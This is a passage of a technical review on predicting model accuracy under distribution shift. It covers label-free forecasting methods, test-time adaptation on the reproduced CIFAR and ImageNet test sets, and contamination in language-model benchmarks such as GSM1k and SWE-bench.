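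For each network, Deng and colleagues fitted a line between this score and accuracy on 95 corrupted test sets. In their plots, CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 and all three versions of ImageNetV2 lie near these lines. This is the best evidence that a relationship fitted to corrupted test sets can predict accuracy on reproduced ones. But the plots cover almost the whole range of accuracies, so the prediction for a test set that looks close to the line could still be wrong by several percentage points, about as much as the drop to be predicted.

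### Forecasts from a network's confidence

Guillory and colleagues favour difference of confidences (DoC), which subtracts a network's average confidence on the new images from its average confidence on the original ones. They used this difference in their regressions and cut the error in predicted accuracy on natural shifts by 46% compared with other methods. That figure averages over very different shifts, so it is weak evidence about ImageNetV2 alone.

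DoC also works without a regression, by using the fall in average confidence as the predicted fall in accuracy. If a network's accuracy on the original test set is 95% and its average confidence drops from 97% to 93% on the new one, the predicted accuracy is 91%. This corrects for overconfidence on the original images but not for any additional overconfidence on the new ones.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a confidence threshold so that the share of original test images above it equals the network's accuracy on that test. For a network that is 95% accurate, 95% of the original images exceed the threshold. The share of new images above the threshold is the predicted accuracy. Baek and colleagues found that ATC often fails for networks with low accuracy on the shifted test, while ALine works equally well for weak and strong networks.

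*ALSA* uses the network's raw class scores, called logits, instead of its confidence. Converting logits to probabilities discards some information, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. ALSA places learned reference points, called anchors, among the logits of the original test images. Each anchor raises or lowers the estimated chance that a nearby prediction is correct, and its influence fades with distance. If an image is far from every anchor, ALSA estimates that its prediction is no more likely to be correct than a random guess. ALSA then averages these chances over the new images to predict accuracy. Its two variants differ only in how quickly an anchor's influence fades.

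The table gives average errors in percentage points. The papers tested different collections of networks, so small differences between them mean little.

| Method | Tested in | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALine-D | Baek and colleagues | 1.11 | 3.93 | 2.06 |
| Agreement taken directly as accuracy | Baek and colleagues | 5.98 | 5.42 | 6.70 |
| ATC | Baek and colleagues | 1.21 | 4.35 | 1.14 |
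| ATC | *ALSA* | 1.27 | 4.59 | 0.75 |
| DoC without regression | Baek and colleagues | 3.87 | 7.64 | 11.50 |
| DoC | *ALSA* | 4.69 | 7.84 | 2.68 |
| ALSA, Gaussian variant | *ALSA* | 1.22 | 4.19 | 3.22 |
| ALSA, exponential variant | *ALSA* | 2.83 | 0.61 | 4.07 |

No method is best on all three reproductions. ATC has the lowest error on ImageNetV2, and ALine-D has the lowest on CIFAR-10.1. The exponential variant of ALSA is very accurate on CIFAR-10.2 but worse than the Gaussian variant on the other two, and a forecaster without labels couldn't have known when to use it. The Gaussian variant, the paper's default, has almost the same errors as ATC and ALine-D on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2.

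The choice of networks can matter more than the method. DoC's predictions were off by 11.5 points on ImageNetV2 in one paper and 2.7 in the other. Baek and colleagues used about 50 pretrained networks from a public library, and differences in how these were trained may have affected their confidence.

### Why CIFAR-10.2 is harder to forecast

In five of the eight rows, the error is about three points higher on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10.1, and in a sixth it is almost four points higher. These methods work in different ways, so the similar gaps probably mean that they all miss the same thing. The agreement lines also imply that the two remakes are almost equally hard. For a network with 95% accuracy, their forecasts for the two are only one point apart, while those from the accuracy lines are more than four points apart.

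Wrong labels, which *Deephys* found in CIFAR-10.2, would have this effect. Changing some of a test set's labels but none of its images would lower measured accuracy and leave every label-free forecast the same. Suppose the network's real accuracy is 87.6%, as the agreement forecast predicts, and its predictions never match a wrong label. Measured accuracy would then fall to 83.6% if about 5% of the labels were wrong.

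Another possible cause is that the networks share confident mistakes. If many networks misclassify the same cats as dogs, their predictions agree and may have high confidence, so neither agreement nor confidence reveals the errors. Having several people relabel CIFAR-10.2 without seeing the existing labels would help to separate the two explanations. Until then, it is unclear how much of the four-point error comes from the forecasts and how much from faults in the test set.

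The exponential variant of ALSA has errors of 2.83 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 0.61 points on CIFAR-10.2, which are consistent with both explanations. If it simply forecasts lower accuracy than the other methods do, its forecasts would be too low on CIFAR-10.1 and about right on CIFAR-10.2.

### When a high R² misleads

Researchers often judge a forecasting score by its R² with true accuracy instead of its error in percentage points. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can mislead. In one example, a score had an R² of 0.912 but ranked the models poorly. A few very inaccurate models lay far from the rest, and a line from them to the main cluster accounted for most of the variation. In another, R² was 0.881 although the score rose as accuracy fell, so the model with the highest score was one of the worst.

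Yu and colleagues therefore prefer Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's predicted and true rank. It is 1 if the predicted order is perfect and −1 if it is exactly reversed. In the two examples above, ρ was 0.475 and −0.911.

They tested ten methods on 29 shifted datasets. The table shows four of the methods on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and the reproductions.

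| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.991 | 0.850 | 0.807 | 0.996 |
| ATC | 0.951 | 0.717 | 0.780 | 0.993 |
| DoC | 0.884 | 0.423 | 0.364 | 0.958 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.934 | 0.526 | 0.511 | 0.260 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods work well on synthetic corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts. For the CIFAR-10 remakes, though, part of the difference may come from test set size. The remakes have about 2,000 images each, while CIFAR-10-C has 50,000 for each type of corruption. If the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of one point and each measured accuracy contains 0.4 points of independent sampling noise, even perfect predictions of true accuracy would have an expected correlation of only about 0.93 with measured accuracy. With a standard deviation of half a point, that correlation falls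 to about 0.78. The 57 CIFAR-10 models came from 19 architectures, each trained three times, so many of them probably had nearly equal accuracies.

Results with the nuclear norm show that a method's success also depends on whether it is used to compare test sets or networks. Deng and colleagues used the norm to compare one network's accuracy on many test sets, while Yu and colleagues used it to compare 109 networks on ImageNetV2. Some networks are consistently more confident than others, which doesn't matter when only one network is involved but can ruin a comparison between networks. DoC subtracts each network's confidence on the original test set, which may explain why it orders the same 109 networks much better than the nuclear norm does.

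Rank correlation ignores errors that are the same for every model. If all the forecasts are four points too high, the order can still be perfect. Agreement had similar rank correlations on the two CIFAR-10 remakes, 0.850 and 0.807, even though ALine-D's average error was more than three times as large on CIFAR-10.2. Rank correlation is useful for choosing a model, but the error in points is more useful to someone who needs to know whether accuracy will be 84% or 88%. On a reproduction with a tight trend line, ranking models by their accuracy on the original test set already works well, but the ten methods in ODP-Bench don't include this.

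### A line made by broken models

A high R² can even come from models that have learned nothing useful. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on data from California to predict whether working adults in the United States earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on other places, including Puerto Rico. For some of the classifiers, they first turned each person's record into text and had a language model convert that text into a list of 4,096 numbers.

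Many of the classifiers trained on these numbers collapsed, giving the same answer for everyone. In one group tested on Puerto Rico, 61.58% had collapsed. A collapsed classifier's accuracy is the share of people in the class it always predicts, so all these classifiers landed on the same point in the plot. R² was much higher than for classifiers trained on the original records, although the working classifiers showed no clear linear trend. The collapsed classifiers even seemed to be among the best in Puerto Rico, because most people in the data there earned less than $50,000.

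This effect can be strong. Suppose 40% of the models have uncorrelated accuracies on the two tests, with a standard deviation of two percentage points on each. The other 60% have collapsed to the same pair of accuracies, each six percentage points from the first group's mean on that test. R² is then 0.71 across all the models, although it is zero among the models that work.

The models' accuracies on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 vary widely, so the tight lines there don't come from many identical points. But a few collapsed networks could still disrupt a label-free forecast. Two networks that always predict "cat" agree on every image in both the original and reproduced test sets, and the probit of 100% is infinite, so ALine couldn't include that pair in its line fit. Such networks are easy to find and remove without labels, because their predictions never change.

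## Models adapted at test time

Test-time adaptation updates a trained network on the unlabelled images it has to classify. Under Gaussian noise, it raises accuracy and makes the relationship between networks' accuracy on the original and noisy test sets, which is otherwise scattered, almost perfectly linear. On CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, most adaptation methods leave the linear trend as tight as before and either lower accuracy slightly or hardly change it, so gains on noisy images poorly predict gains on reproduced test sets.

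### What adaptation changes

Many image networks contain batch-normalization layers, which keep each internal feature on a standard scale. For a feature value z, such a layer computes

g · (z − μ) / σ + h,

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and g and h are numbers learned in training. An ordinary network keeps the μ and σ of its training images when it classifies new ones.

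The simplest kind of adaptation recomputes each feature's mean μ and standard deviation σ on the test images. Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, but a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 on noisy ones. With the clean statistics, an average noisy image is normalized to 3, and the later layers receive values that were rare in training. Recomputing the statistics on the noisy images brings that average back to 0.

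Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested this on ImageNet-C. An ordinary ResNet-50 went from 39.2% to 50.7% accuracy when it took its statistics from all 50,000 images with the same corruption and severity. With only eight images at a time, it still reached 48.6%. For such small batches, they mix the old and new means,

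μ = N/(N + n) · μ_train + n/(N + n) · μ_test,

and do the same for the variances. Here n is the number of test images and N sets the weight of the training statistics. With N = 16 and n = 8, the test images get a third of the weight.

TENT, an early method that *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) calls pioneering, also adjusts g and h. Its objective, which *Tent* (2020) sets out, is to lower the entropy of the network's predictions,

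H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability that the network gives to class c. With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90–10 prediction has 0.33, so lower entropy means more confidence. It doesn't have to mean more accuracy. A network that put every image in the same class with certainty would have an entropy of zero.

### From scatter to a line under Gaussian noise

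Kim and colleagues tested seven adaptation methods on nine shifts, with more than 30 network architectures (over 40 according to their introduction). On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, recomputing statistics raised the R² for accuracy from 0.18 to 0.99 and the R² for agreement from 0.39 to 0.99. With TENT, both R² values round to 1.0. Their introduction swaps the 0.18 and 0.39, but both trends were weak without adaptation either way.

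To explain this, Kim and colleagues looked at the features that each network passes to its final linear classifier. Miller and colleagues had proved that accuracies fall on a line if a shift rescales the class means and the covariance without changing their direction or shape. Kim and colleagues compared clean and noisy features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

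| Networks | Similarity of class means | Similarity of covariances | Theoretical slope | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not adapted | 0.691 | 0.750 | – | – |
| Recomputed statistics | 0.988 | 0.972 | 0.751 | 0.758 |
| TENT | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.753 | 0.778 |

A similarity of 0.691 corresponds to an angle of 46 degrees, and 0.990 to 8 degrees. After adaptation, the noise therefore mostly rescales the features. The theoretical slope, calculated from the average change in the size of the means and covariances, is close to the slope of the fitted line.

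The match is good evidence, but it explains the slope better than it explains how closely the networks follow the line. The theorem covers many linear classifiers that share one set of features, whereas each of these networks has its own. For the networks to fall on one line, the theoretical slope must also be about the same for all of them, and after TENT it has a standard deviation of 0.072. For networks with 95% accuracy on clean images, that variation alone would produce a scatter of about 0.12 probits, or several percentage points between networks. Kim and colleagues say they don't have a complete theoretical justification.

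A tighter line makes label-free forecasts more accurate. For Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, the average error of ALine, a forecasting method based on agreement, fell to 2.34 points with TENT. The paper gives the error without adaptation as 10.76 points in its results and 11.99 in its introduction. Across all CIFAR-10-C corruptions, ALine-D's error fell from 5.87 points to 0.77. The benefit was much smaller on ImageNet-C, where the error fell from 5.95 points to 4.57 with TENT and rose slightly, to 6.09, with recomputed statistics alone.

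Both axes of these plots show the accuracy of adapted networks. After each update on a batch of noisy images, the network classifies that batch and a batch of clean images. A forecast therefore starts from the adapted network's accuracy on the original test set, so the forecaster needs labelled original images during adaptation. A small sample may be enough, since on CIFAR-10-C forecasts using 5% of the original images were almost as good as those using half.

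### Predictable accuracy can still be low

Even when the line is tight, accuracy on the shifted test set can be low. If a shift shrinks the class means to 30% of their size and changes nothing else, the theorem gives a perfect line with a slope of 0.3. Two-class classifiers with 90% and 95% accuracy on clean images would then score 65% and 69% on the shifted ones, as the line predicts, which is not far above guessing.

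Kim and colleagues also found a nearly perfect line after adaptation on ImageNet with shot noise, another kind of pixel noise, although accuracy was still about 40 points lower than on clean images. Conversely, an adaptation method could raise every network's accuracy by reducing the spread of its features, yet leave the means and covariances misaligned and the accuracies scattered.

### Accuracy on the reproductions

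Most research on adaptation uses synthetic corruptions. For example, *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compares three methods on CIFAR-10-C. In *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models*, Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2024) also tested methods on two reproduced test sets, whose images came in random order. They searched for the best settings of each method, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the losses below. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the CIFAR-10-C figures averaged over all corruptions and severities.

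| Method | Part adapted | CIFAR-10.1 | ImageNetV2 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.25 | 63.18 | 73.46 |
| Recomputed statistics | Feature layers | 86.45 | 62.69 | 85.41 |
| TENT | Feature layers | 86.75 | 63.00 | 87.57 |
| SHOT | Feature layers | 86.50 | 62.97 | 86.69 |
| SAR | Feature layers | 86.45 | 62.99 | 85.46 |
| T3A | Final classifier | 88.28 | 62.86 | 74.94 |
| STAD (their own method) | Final classifier | 88.42 | 62.39 | 76.99 |

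The four methods that adapt the feature layers gained 12 to 14 points on the corruptions but lost 1.5 to 1.8 on CIFAR-10.1. STAD's gain on CIFAR-10.1 amounts to about three more correct images out of 2,000. On ImageNetV2, no method beat the unadapted network.

*Reliable Test-Time Adaptation via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of their paper, compared the actual change in accuracy with ALine's forecast. Each cell below gives the actual change, then the forecast, in percentage points. ETA works like TENT but learns only from images on which the network is already fairly confident.

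| Method | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHOT | −2.30, −1.51 | −1.70, −1.64 | −0.27, −2.50 | +24.53, +13.45 |
| TENT | −2.10, −1.68 | −1.80, −1.65 | −1.18, −3.42 | +25.79, +14.64 |
| ETA | −2.25, −1.33 | −1.40, −0.66 | −10.34, −12.60 | +30.25, +22.82 |
| SAR | −2.30, −1.56 | −1.90, −1.44 | −0.21, −2.40 | +31.28, +22.19 |

Every forecast has the right sign, so a user without any labels could have learned that adaptation would not help on the reproductions. The sizes are less reliable, and on ImageNetV2 all four forecasts overstate the loss in accuracy by about 2.2 points. Each loss is calculated from the same forecast for the unadapted network, and ALine's forecasts for ImageNetV2 tend to be about two points too high. If the forecast for the unadapted network was too high and those for the adapted networks were about right, all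 four losses would be overstated by the same amount.

ETA's ten-point loss is the only large one, and it probably depends on the settings. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) tested EATA, a version of ETA that also penalises changes to important weights. With the best settings, EATA, TENT and SAR all scored 58.9% on ImageNetV2, compared with 58.7% for the unadapted ResNet-50. With the settings that gave the lowest entropy, TENT fell to 55.8%.

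Two other methods in that study, AdaContrast and MEMO, did much better, reaching 62.3% and 63.2%. Both use altered copies of each test image. MEMO makes the network's average prediction over the copies more confident, then resets the network before the next image. Apart from some results on images sorted by class, these are the largest gains on a reproduction in any of these studies, but the starting accuracy was unusually low. The ordinary ResNet-50 in Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison scored 63.1% on ImageNetV2 without any adaptation. The altered copies may have made up for something in the set-up, such as how the images were cropped, rather than for the shift. Running MEMO on a network that starts at 63% would settle this.

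### The small gain from test-time training

One method did produce a gain on CIFAR-10.1. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a network jointly to classify images and to predict whether an image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The correct rotation is known for any image because the program applies it. At test time, they trained the network for ten steps on the rotation task with copies of a single test image, classified that image, and then restored the earlier weights.

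The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column applies the CIFAR-10.1 line of Baek and colleagues to each network's original accuracy.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Line's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.1 | 82.6 | 82.1 |
| Trained on both tasks | 91.9 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| With test-time training | 92.1 | 84.1 | 83.5 |

Test-time training added 0.8 points on CIFAR-10.1, or 16 images. It also added 0.2 points on the original test, and the linear trend predicts that this would raise CIFAR-10.1 accuracy by 0.3 points. The remaining half point, or ten images, may be a gain in effective robustness. But if the method changed whether 3% of the CIFAR-10.1 images were classified correctly, the standard error of the gain there would be about 0.4 points, so the extra half point could easily be chance. Sun and colleagues describe the improvement as small relative to the drop in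 accuracy.

### Why there is little to repair

Recomputing the statistics helps when the shift changes a feature in the same way in most images. Gaussian noise does this because it applies the same kind of disturbance to every image. Schneider and colleagues tested this by shuffling the ImageNet-C images so that each batch mixed corruptions and severities. The images were as damaged as before, but adaptation lowered the error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%.

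The photographs in a reproduced test set share no such disturbance. Some are harder than the originals, for different reasons, and the average and spread of each feature hardly change. Schneider and colleagues found that, as batches grew, accuracy with recomputed statistics approached the unadapted network's accuracy on ImageNetV2, just as it did on the original ImageNet test. They conclude that ImageNetV2 does not differ from the ImageNet training images in any systematic way that better statistics could correct.

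Adaptation can still lower accuracy, because a batch gives only a rough estimate of the statistics. Suppose the feature's mean in the earlier example moves from 2 to 2.02 on a reproduction. If each image supplies one value, the mean of 100 images has a standard error of 0.1, five times the shift that adaptation is meant to correct. This could explain the losses on CIFAR-10.1, where Schirmer and colleagues used batches of 100.

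The same reasoning explains why adaptation helps on some natural shifts. Slides from a new hospital differ consistently from the old ones, and TENT cut the average error rate on them from 34% to 14%. It also raised the R² for accuracy and agreement from 0.33 or less to 0.97. Conversely, adaptation can do little for a synthetic disturbance if the network is already insensitive to it. Schneider and colleagues found that a large network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images gained almost nothing from new statistics on ImageNet-C, while the same architecture trained only on ImageNet gained a lot.

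### Where adaptation does not produce a line

The near-perfect lines under Gaussian noise depend on batch normalization. Kim and colleagues compared networks with other designs on the same noisy CIFAR-10 images.

| Networks | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization, not adapted | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| No normalization, not adapted | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Layer normalization, not adapted | 0.56 | 0.86 |
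| No batch normalization, T3A | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Batch normalization, recomputed statistics | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Layer normalization, which is common in vision transformers, computes its statistics within each image, so it has no stored training statistics to replace. Kim and colleagues suggest that batch-normalized networks initially do worse under noise because their stored statistics no longer fit, which also makes the problem easy to fix. In other networks, the effect of the shift is spread over all the weights. SAR made the linear trends of vision transformers tighter, but less consistently.

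Networks adapted with different settings, such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, usually fall on one line, so a user can choose the settings that give the highest accuracy on the original test. On CIFAR-10-C with TENT, this choice came within 0.4 points of the best available accuracy on average. On ImageNet-C, however, networks with very small learning rates, such as 0.00001, fell off the line, and choosing a learning rate this way gave accuracy 9.7 points below the best available. With test-time training, when only the learning rate varied, networks with higher accuracy on the original test had lower accuracy on corrupted images.

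On a reproduction, the order of the images can matter more than any of these settings. Schirmer and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10.1 images by class, so that most batches contained a single class. Normalizing with statistics recomputed on such a batch removes the features that identify the class along with the shift. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 23.8% on the same images, and on ImageNetV2 it fell from 62.7% to 43.2%. Some methods that adapt only the final classifier gained from the sorting, because each batch contained fewer classes to confuse. With STAD, accuracy on ImageNetV2 rose from 62.4% to 81.5%. A trend line fitted to results on shuffled images would not predict these losses or gains.

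## Rewritten language-model tests: GSM1k and its successors

CIFAR-10.1 showed little sign of an adaptivity gap, although researchers had tuned image classifiers on the old test for almost ten years. Language models face a larger risk because they learn from huge collections of web text, which may include the test questions and their answers, a problem called contamination. A contaminated model scores higher than its skill warrants on the original test but not on a reproduction, so it falls below the trend line of uncontaminated models.

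### How memorization scatters the points

Suppose two language models can each answer 70% of new questions, but one has memorized a tenth of the old test. It gets all of those questions right and 70% of the others, so its old score is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 70 = 73%, while the other model scores 70%. On a reproduction, both score 70%. In a trend plot, the two models are at the same height but three percentage points apart horizontally, so only a flat line could pass through both.

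A harder test has a different effect. If no model has memorized anything and the new questions lower every model's accuracy by 0.25 probits, models that scored 70%, 80% and 90% on the old test will score 61%, 72% and 85% on the new one. The models all lie on one line, and those that tied on the old test still tie on the new one.

In general, memorizing a share m of the test raises a model's score from s to s + m(1 − s). If every model had memorized the same share, the points would again lie on a line,

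new accuracy = (old accuracy − m) / (1 − m).

The scatter therefore comes from differences in how much the models have memorized, and a tight line can't rule out contamination that they all share.

In *CoEval* (2026), a small language model fine-tuned to memorize 200 science questions scored 100% on them and 74% on 100 fresh questions. The clean base model scored 62.5% and 53%, so the gap between the two sets grew from about 10 points to 26. Accuracy on the fresh questions also rose by 21 points, so the model had learned something useful as well as memorizing answers.

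Even when we know that a model has seen a test, it is hard to predict how much this raised its score. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), adding three copies of six tests to the fine-tuning data gave a model an average accuracy of 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for clean data. Its score on one mathematics competition rose from 21.7% to 40.0%, but on another it stayed at 77.5%. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that further training on fresh data reduces the effect in small models.

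### How GSM1k copies GSM8K

GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues followed the example of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet remakes and commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k.

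Each human writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with the same number of solution steps. The mix of easy and hard problems followed GSM8K's, and the writers could not use chatbots. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. After a further quality check, 1,375 of the 2,108 problems remained. The researchers removed another 170 to make the sizes of the answers match those in GSM8K.

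They checked the match in three ways:

- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 for GSM8K and 4.36 for GSM1k.
- Nineteen people tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of a group of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- Two language models whose training data all predate GSM8K had similar accuracy on both sets.

These checks would detect a large difference in difficulty, but GSM1k could still be slightly harder, because with 14 people the difference in problems solved has a standard error of about 0.4. The results from old language models add little evidence, since the largest GPT-2 solved less than 1% of either set.

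### Which models dropped

The table shows some of the results in percent, with drops in percentage points. The standard prompt includes five solved problems from GSM8K's training set. The alternative prompt uses solved problems from elsewhere and a slightly different answer format.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
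| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3-medium (128k) | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0 | 75.5 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern more weakly. The strongest models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. A general difference in difficulty can't explain this split, because it would have lowered the strongest models' scores too.

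The problem hardly shows in R², which is about 0.99 in raw accuracy across all 63 models that Zhang and colleagues list. This is nearly as high as on CIFAR-10.1, because the models' accuracies range from 1% to 93%. Among the 28 models above 70% on GSM8K, R² is 0.88. Math-Shepherd falls from 12th place on GSM8K to 20th on GSM1k, so GSM8K would mislead someone choosing among good models.

The prompt format accounts for part of the scatter. With the alternative prompt, the average drop over all 63 models shrinks from 2.1 points to 1.5, and some individual results change substantially. One DeepSeek mathematics model went from 3.1 points better on GSM1k to 6.4 points worse. Its GSM8K accuracy rose from 18.7% to 76.0%, so its low score with the standard prompt probably reflected its answer format more than its arithmetic. The large drops of Yi-6B-Chat and Math-Shepherd are more convincing because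 they appear with both prompts.

### Memorization and its rivals

If memorization causes the drop, models that have seen GSM8K should find its text more predictable. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the log-likelihood per character,

(1/c) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where c is the number of characters in a test problem and p is the probability that the model gives to each successive piece of text. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the drop (p = 0.03). The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as r², but its analysis gives it as the correlation itself, which makes the relationship weaker than the abstract suggests.

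Some models don't fit the pattern. Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest likelihood and its instruction-tuned version the highest, yet their drops were 2.0 and 2.6 points. Math-Shepherd had a large drop but a fairly low likelihood. The Llemma models, whose public training data contain a few GSM8K problems, had high likelihoods and almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaked questions are only part of the cause. Developers may also have trained on similar problems, or chosen among versions of a model by their GSM8K scores. Choosing by score would create the kind of adaptivity gap that researchers had looked for in image classifiers.

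*Excess Separability* (2026), which proposes looking for contamination in a model's internal representations, points out that accuracy alone can't distinguish memorization from imperfect matching or overfitting to GSM8K's style. Evidence from other methods suggests that GSM8K has leaked. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a contamination detector applied to four small models flagged between 21% and 78% of the GSM8K samples, but none in a version with redefined arithmetic operators, which the models could not have seen before.

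The strongest models may have memorized part of GSM8K even though their scores didn't drop. By the formula above, a model that can solve 93% of new problems gains only 0.7 points from memorizing a tenth of the test, and 3.5 points from memorizing half. Zhang and colleagues think that strong models probably saw GSM8K too but can solve new problems anyway. As evidence, they note that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone. Their explanation is reasonable but hard to confirm. Mistral Medium's drop would correspond to memorizing 14% of the test. Memorizing the same share would raise Mistral Large's score by only 2.1 points, and the standard error of its drop is 1.4.

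### Newer mathematics and coding tests

Later projects renewed other tests. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) used each year's mathematics competitions, including the AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) collected new tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 in which an AI agent must fix a reported problem in real software. *YourBench* (2025) generated new questions for parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. MaxxBench edits tasks from DeepSWE, which Epoch AI describes as 113 coding tasks written from scratch, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated the comparison with two recent models.

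| New test | Size | Relation to the original | Model rankings | Authors' explanation for departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30 problems | Next year's edition | Rank correlation above 0.8 with two other 2025 competitions | Contamination of AIME 2024 |
| SWE-rebench | 294 tasks | Same kind of source, but automated selection | Two neighbouring pairs swap among seven models | Possibly contamination |
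| YourBench's MMLU | Eight subjects | Questions written by AI | Identical for the averages of seven models | Harder questions |
| MaxxBench | 89 tasks | Changed requirements or starting code | Both retested models keep their order | Overfitting to familiar tasks |

The AIME shows the clearest signs of contamination. To allow for changes in difficulty, Balunovic and colleagues compared the models with human contestants, assuming that a given human percentile represents the same performance each year. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this predicts, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition. A ten-point gap for one model could be chance, because with 30 problems and four attempts at each, the difference between two years has a standard error of about five points at 80% accuracy. Chance can't explain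 40 points, and a year that was harder for all models wouldn't explain why one model's gap was so much larger. New competitions aren't perfectly clean either, since Balunovic and colleagues found problems online similar to eight from AIME 2025, though these were mostly easy and didn't affect the overall results.

The coding results look more like the effect of a harder test. The table compares all seven models for which Badertdinov and colleagues give both scores, in percent of tasks solved. The last column is the share of the old test that a model would need to have memorized to explain its drop.

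| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 | Memorized share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March) | 39.7 | 21.3 | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December) | 35.2 | 21.9 | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1 | 11.2 | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0 | 12.2 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3 | 9.3 | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8 | 5.3 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 4.9 | 3.2 | 2% |

All seven models lie within two points of the line

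new score = 0.53 × old score + 1.9,

with an R² of 0.96. Memorization could produce this pattern only if the share rose fairly steadily with the model's score. That is possible, since stronger models may also remember more, but harder tasks are a simpler explanation. People had screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while Badertdinov and colleagues selected theirs automatically and acknowledge that some may be unclear or impossible to solve.

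*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) found an even larger difference. An agent that solved 43.2% of the SWE-bench tasks solved at most 19.25% of newly collected ones. The paper suggests that overfitting may be a cause, partly because the best agent solved 23.0% of the new tasks from software projects already in SWE-bench but 18.9% of those from other projects, which are generally simpler. But familiarity with the projects seems to explain only about four points of the drop. Most of the drop also appears on new tasks from the old projects, where it could occur because agents had memorized solutions to the original tasks or because the new tasks are harder.

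There is direct evidence that models have seen SWE-bench Verified. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, every leading model could reproduce the official solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends replacing the benchmark. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), OpenAI also examined 138 failures by its o3 model and blamed 59.4% of them on the benchmark's own flawed tests.

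Stricter grading can also change rankings on the same tasks. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter checks to half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which caught faulty solutions that had previously passed. The top five agents lost 14.6 points on average, and all of the top 30 changed places. A change in ranking on a new coding test is therefore weak evidence of contamination unless both tests are graded equally strictly.

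### Questions written or reworded by AI

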